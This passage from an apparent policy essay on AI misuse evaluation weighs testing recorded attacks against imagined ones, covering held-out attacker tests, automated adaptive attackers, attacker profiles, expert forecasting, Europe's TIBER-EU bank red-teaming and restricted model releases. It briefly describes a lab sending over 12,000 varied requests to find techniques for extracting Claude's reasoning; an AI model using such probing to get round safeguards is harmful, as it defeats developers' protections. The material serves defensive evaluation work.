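People who accept all this still disagree about what to test first. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that testers should focus much more on what attackers adopt. A benchmark score measures ability, but risk also depends on how often attackers will use that ability and how much harm they will do with it. The two researchers think attackers are likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. They want researchers to consider these factors before building a test, so that nobody spends months measuring an ability that has little real-world effect.

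Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer adversarial examples, images with small changes calculated to fool a classifier, as a cautionary case. A 2013 paper started a field with thousands of publications, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which a criminal used the mathematical method to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use a simpler method, such as wearing a mask.

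Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tried their approach on chatbots as hacking assistants. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that an attacker might ask in the middle of a job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered between 90% and 99% of them, and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. Despite these figures, they judged the risk to be moderate, because the answers sped up work that the attacker already understood and did not let anyone attack on a much larger scale.

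Their evidence on phishing is less convincing. They note that the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and conclude that the difficulty of writing emails probably wasn't holding phishers back. That may be true, but complaint figures are a poor measure of adoption. The scam compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI all used ChatGPT daily. These workers mostly ran longer scams than phishing, but their daily use shows that a tool can be in constant use before any change appears in crime statistics.

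The opposing view is that tests should be based on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused those abilities. This view is strongest for rare catastrophes. If the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack were 20% a year, there would still be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of four years without one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety. It would be even weaker if the models of those years had been too poor at biology to help.

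The few biology cases on record are also hard to interpret. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its five cases intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Researchers may not know what their own work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Testers who wait for a clear case of somebody building a biological weapon with AI might not see one until after an attack.

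Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipate the reply that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, and that broad capability tests provide early warning. They accept that their own framework is probably missing important factors. But researchers can't test everything or build defences against everything, so they need some way to set priorities. Their framework also takes severity into account, so it wouldn't dismiss biological attacks merely because they are rare. (They apply it only to cyberattacks.)

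Capability tests also have limits. Zhang points out that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Capability results can also cause false alarms, as research on adversarial examples may have done.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the four reasons for adoption can be applied to an attack that nobody has tried yet. In January 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack could save criminals a lot of labour and let them attack more targets. Ten months later, Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 campaign, in which spies, rather than ransomware criminals, had automated much of an intrusion. Lukošiūtė and Swanda were still right about which kind of work attackers would want to automate, and their warning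 didn't depend on counting cases.

For fraud and ordinary hacking, where there are thousands of cases and a missed method usually does limited damage, it makes sense to start with what attackers do. For biology, testers should start with what the model can do and use real cases mainly to check their assumptions.

### Attackers that the safeguards haven't seen

Developers can estimate how well a defence will work against new attackers by withholding data on some known attackers from the people who build it. Suppose a company has detailed records of attacks by ten groups. It trains its filter on eight of them and tests it on new requests from all ten. If the filter catches 95% of requests from the eight groups and 60% from the other two, 60% is the better estimate of how much it will catch from a new attacker.

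Two groups make a small sample, so the company should repeat the exercise until each group has been hidden once. It can then train the final filter on all ten groups, so the filter it releases is no weaker for the measurement. It could also divide the cases by date, training on everything up to March and testing on cases from April onwards. That would show directly how well earlier cases prepared the filter for later ones.

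The results described earlier suggest that such gaps can be large. One filter caught nearly all fake tax scams but no romance scams, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse on new software flaws than on the original exploit benchmark. The second result concerns ability, and the new flaws may also have been harder. An average over familiar cases would have hidden both differences.

Held-out attackers still come from cases that investigators caught, which biases the sample, and they can't represent methods invented after the company collected its records.

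An automated adaptive attacker can try attacks that are not in the records of past misuse. It is a model that sends a request, reads the answer and changes its approach until it succeeds or uses up its allowance. Goldstein and Sastry give two reasons to expect this to work. First, judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model may be able to recognise harmful answers from a more capable model. Second, a model can generate far more test cases than people can, at much lower cost.

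Real attackers already search this way. One lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which worked. Anthropic reports that the vast majority failed. The lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger operation.

Nearly every attempt failed, so a fixed test that reported the average result would have made the defence look excellent. But the lab needed only a few successes, and an attacker who learned from each failure could have found them sooner. Evaluators should therefore report how much effort the best attack took, as well as how often attacks failed.

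OpenAI and Anthropic both use automated attackers, which are good at exploring variations within the setting that a tester gives them. That setting is usually a conversation with one model or a task in a sandbox, so the attacker could not hire gig workers to make video calls, as the dating-app studio did, or send refused requests to a competitor's model. People still have to think of those possibilities and build them into the test.

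### Profiles and forecasts

A single case describes one attacker, with one set of skills and one budget. Zhang proposes replacing it with a profile of six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A tester can then change one attribute and see what difference it makes. For example, the bird flu researcher had expert knowledge and probably access to a laboratory, but only weak models. The tester could keep the laboratory and give the person less knowledge, or keep the person's attributes the same and supply a stronger model.

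Zhang wants developers to write down the attacker profile before the test, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Of the 12 developers whose safety policies he examined in April 2026, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks. Others use terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Magic, a small developer, is much more specific about cyberattacks, describing someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

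Details like these can change a result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 3% of attempts. Someone in a hurry who makes five attempts has a 14% chance of at least one success, and someone with the time and money for 100 attempts has a 95% chance. A report that the model "can" or "can't" do the task is almost meaningless unless the reader knows which of these people the tester had in mind.

Attacker profiles don't depend on past attacks, so they are useful for imagining new ones, but a tester can also invent any number of them. Six attributes with only three levels each give 729 combinations, many of which describe people who don't exist. None of the attributes covers what the attacker wants. Real cases are the best evidence for choosing among the combinations, and they sometimes show that the profile needs correcting. In the data from banned accounts, an attacker's technical skill was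 only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, so a tester who varied skill alone might learn little.

Expert forecasting can help evaluators decide which profiles and methods to prepare for. Goldstein and Sastry suggest large surveys, or the Delphi method, in which experts give their views, read one another's reasons and revise. They cite research showing that training improves forecasts, but they also describe a mixed record. Experts badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a well-known mathematics benchmark. A review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers found that in most of the papers, fewer than half the forecasts came true.

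Misuse is probably even harder to forecast, because it depends on criminals' choices as well as on technical progress. When Murray and colleagues asked specialists about AI and cybercrime, the specialists disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers.

Short, specific questions would make forecasts more useful. In March 2026, a company could have asked its experts whether anyone would report, within six months, a theft from more than 20 organisations in which AI agents did most of the work. The ShinyHunters case would have answered the question in September. After a few dozen such questions, the company would know whose judgement to trust when deciding which imagined attacks to test.

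### How European banks leave room for the unexpected

Banks have faced the same problem for years, and European regulators have written down a compromise. In 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a method for testing banks with simulated attacks based on threat intelligence. Since January 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has required financial institutions selected by their supervisors to undergo such tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) states that selected banks must normally do so at least every three years. TIBER-EU provides detailed guidance on how to comply with the law.

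The test takes place on the bank's live systems, and the staff who defend them don't know about it. A small control team inside the bank manages the test, identifies critical functions, such as payments, and sets the testers a goal in each system, such as gaining the ability to alter data.

An outside intelligence firm then studies who might attack the bank. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the firm ranks possible attackers by intent and capability and explains why it left others out. It then drafts attack scenarios, usually at least six. The head of the control team chooses at least three, and a separate team of testers spends at least 12 weeks carrying them out.

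Criminals may prepare for months and don't have to obey the law. To make up for this, the bank can give a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, to testers who get stuck. They can then examine the later stages of an attack even if the bank's outer defences hold.

"Scenario X" is the part of the method meant for attacks that nobody has seen. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) describes it as a scenario that doesn't have to follow from threat intelligence and may use techniques that experts expect but have not yet observed. EU rules allow at most one such scenario per test, and it may be based on a "potentially fictive threat". A test needs at least three scenarios, so no more than a third of them can be of this kind, and a bank may choose to include none.

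Scenario X can be a forecast made before the test or a response to a good defence during it. The intelligence firm can leave some details open until the testers are at work. If nobody planned a Scenario X, the testers can turn one of the other scenarios into one during the test, provided that the control team and the supervisor's test manager agree. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) explains that known techniques may fail, or the defenders may spot them easily, and a real attacker would then try something more creative.

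The other scenarios are also designed with future attacks in mind. The ECB tells intelligence firms not to rely on historical data alone and to consider what each attacker is likely to do next. The testers also combine techniques from several attackers instead of replaying one past attack. The limit of one Scenario X is therefore less restrictive than it appears. Everyone involved has to keep the tests secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether a Scenario X has ever anticipated a real attack.

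AI developers could copy several of these features. They could ask investigators to explain which attackers they left out of a test and why, and they could run some tests without telling the staff who monitor for misuse. They could also give the model a leg-up in a capability evaluation by starting it inside a network if it fails to break in.

But the limit of a third is probably too low for AI. A bank changes gradually between tests, so an attack that worked on a similar bank last year is a good guide. In a misuse evaluation, the new model is the attacker's tool, and it may be much better than the tools attackers used in the recorded cases.

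Regulators have begun to imagine such attacks themselves. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, included a hypothetical scenario in its report on AI models with hacking abilities, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*.

### A restricted release as a look ahead

A developer can also learn about future attacks by giving a new model to a few people first. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic did this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, partly to design safeguards before criminals had a similar model.

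The early evidence from banks is encouraging. In May 2026, large US banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems, according to a Reuters story cited in Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Early access meant the banks could repair these weaknesses before an attacker with a comparable model looked for them.

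The benefits were unevenly shared. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, said at the time that euro area banks did not have access to Mythos, and urged them to prepare for it anyway. In July the ECB asked major banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-assisted attacks, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026).

A restricted release also reveals more about the model than about its future attackers. Vetted users look for flaws in order to fix them, so they have no reason to invent a new kind of extortion or work out how to launder the proceeds. Because the developer chose users it trusted, the absence of misuse among them is weak evidence about what others would do. The developer does gain a realistic list of things the model can do, which test writers can combine with profiles of people who would want to do them.

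### Dividing a fixed budget

A company cannot test everything, so it has to divide its effort between recorded attacks and imagined ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100 days for testing. It expects that without testing, known kinds of attack would cause 60 units of harm over the new model's lifetime and new kinds would cause 40.

Suppose also that the company fixes the weaknesses it finds. Ten days of tests on known attacks halve the harm they will cause, because the records show testers where to look. Imagined attacks take 40 days for the same effect, because many of them will never happen. If the company spends k days on known attacks, the harm that remains is:

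Remaining harm = 60 × 2^(−k/10) + 40 × 2^(−(100−k)/40)

| Days on known attacks | Days on imagined attacks | Harm from known kinds | Harm from new kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.2 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| 40 | 60 | 3.8 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 67.1 |

The best split is about 41 days on known attacks and 59 on imagined ones. Known attacks cause more harm, and each day spent on them achieves more at first, but the tests soon run out of weaknesses to find. After 40 days, they have removed all but about 6% of the harm from known attacks, and another day achieves more if spent on imagined ones. Spending no days on known attacks is by far the worst choice in the table.

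The best split depends somewhat on the guesses. If the company expects only 5 units of harm from new kinds of attack, it should spend 65 days on known attacks and 35 on imagined ones. If halving the harm from known attacks takes 30 days instead of 10, the best split is 60 and 40.

If the company is bad at imagining attacks and needs 200 days to halve the harm from new kinds of attack, the best split of the budget is roughly even. But about 34 of the 40 units would remain however the testers used their half. That company should focus less on the split and more on finding better ideas, or release the model to a small group first.

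A company will have to adjust the split between known and imagined attacks as evidence comes in. One useful check is to count how many of the cases investigators have found since the last release were already covered by the existing tests. If the tests covered 18 out of 20, there is little reason to change. If they covered only eight, the company should check whether the other twelve use methods that had already appeared in other companies' reports. If most do, the testers need to spend more time on known attacks. If most are unlike anything on record, the testers should spend more time on imagined ones.

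A large gap between results on familiar and hidden attackers is another reason to shift effort towards imagined attacks. A sudden improvement in an ability that attackers have rarely used, such as moving through a network, is also a reason, because past cases will contain few examples of what a capable model could do with it. The split should also vary by subject, with more time for known attacks in fraud and for imagined ones in biology.

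The developer of an open-weight model should put more of its budget into imagined attacks than a company that runs its own model. The company can add a test, tighten a filter or withdraw access when a new attack method appears, and the open-weight developer can't.
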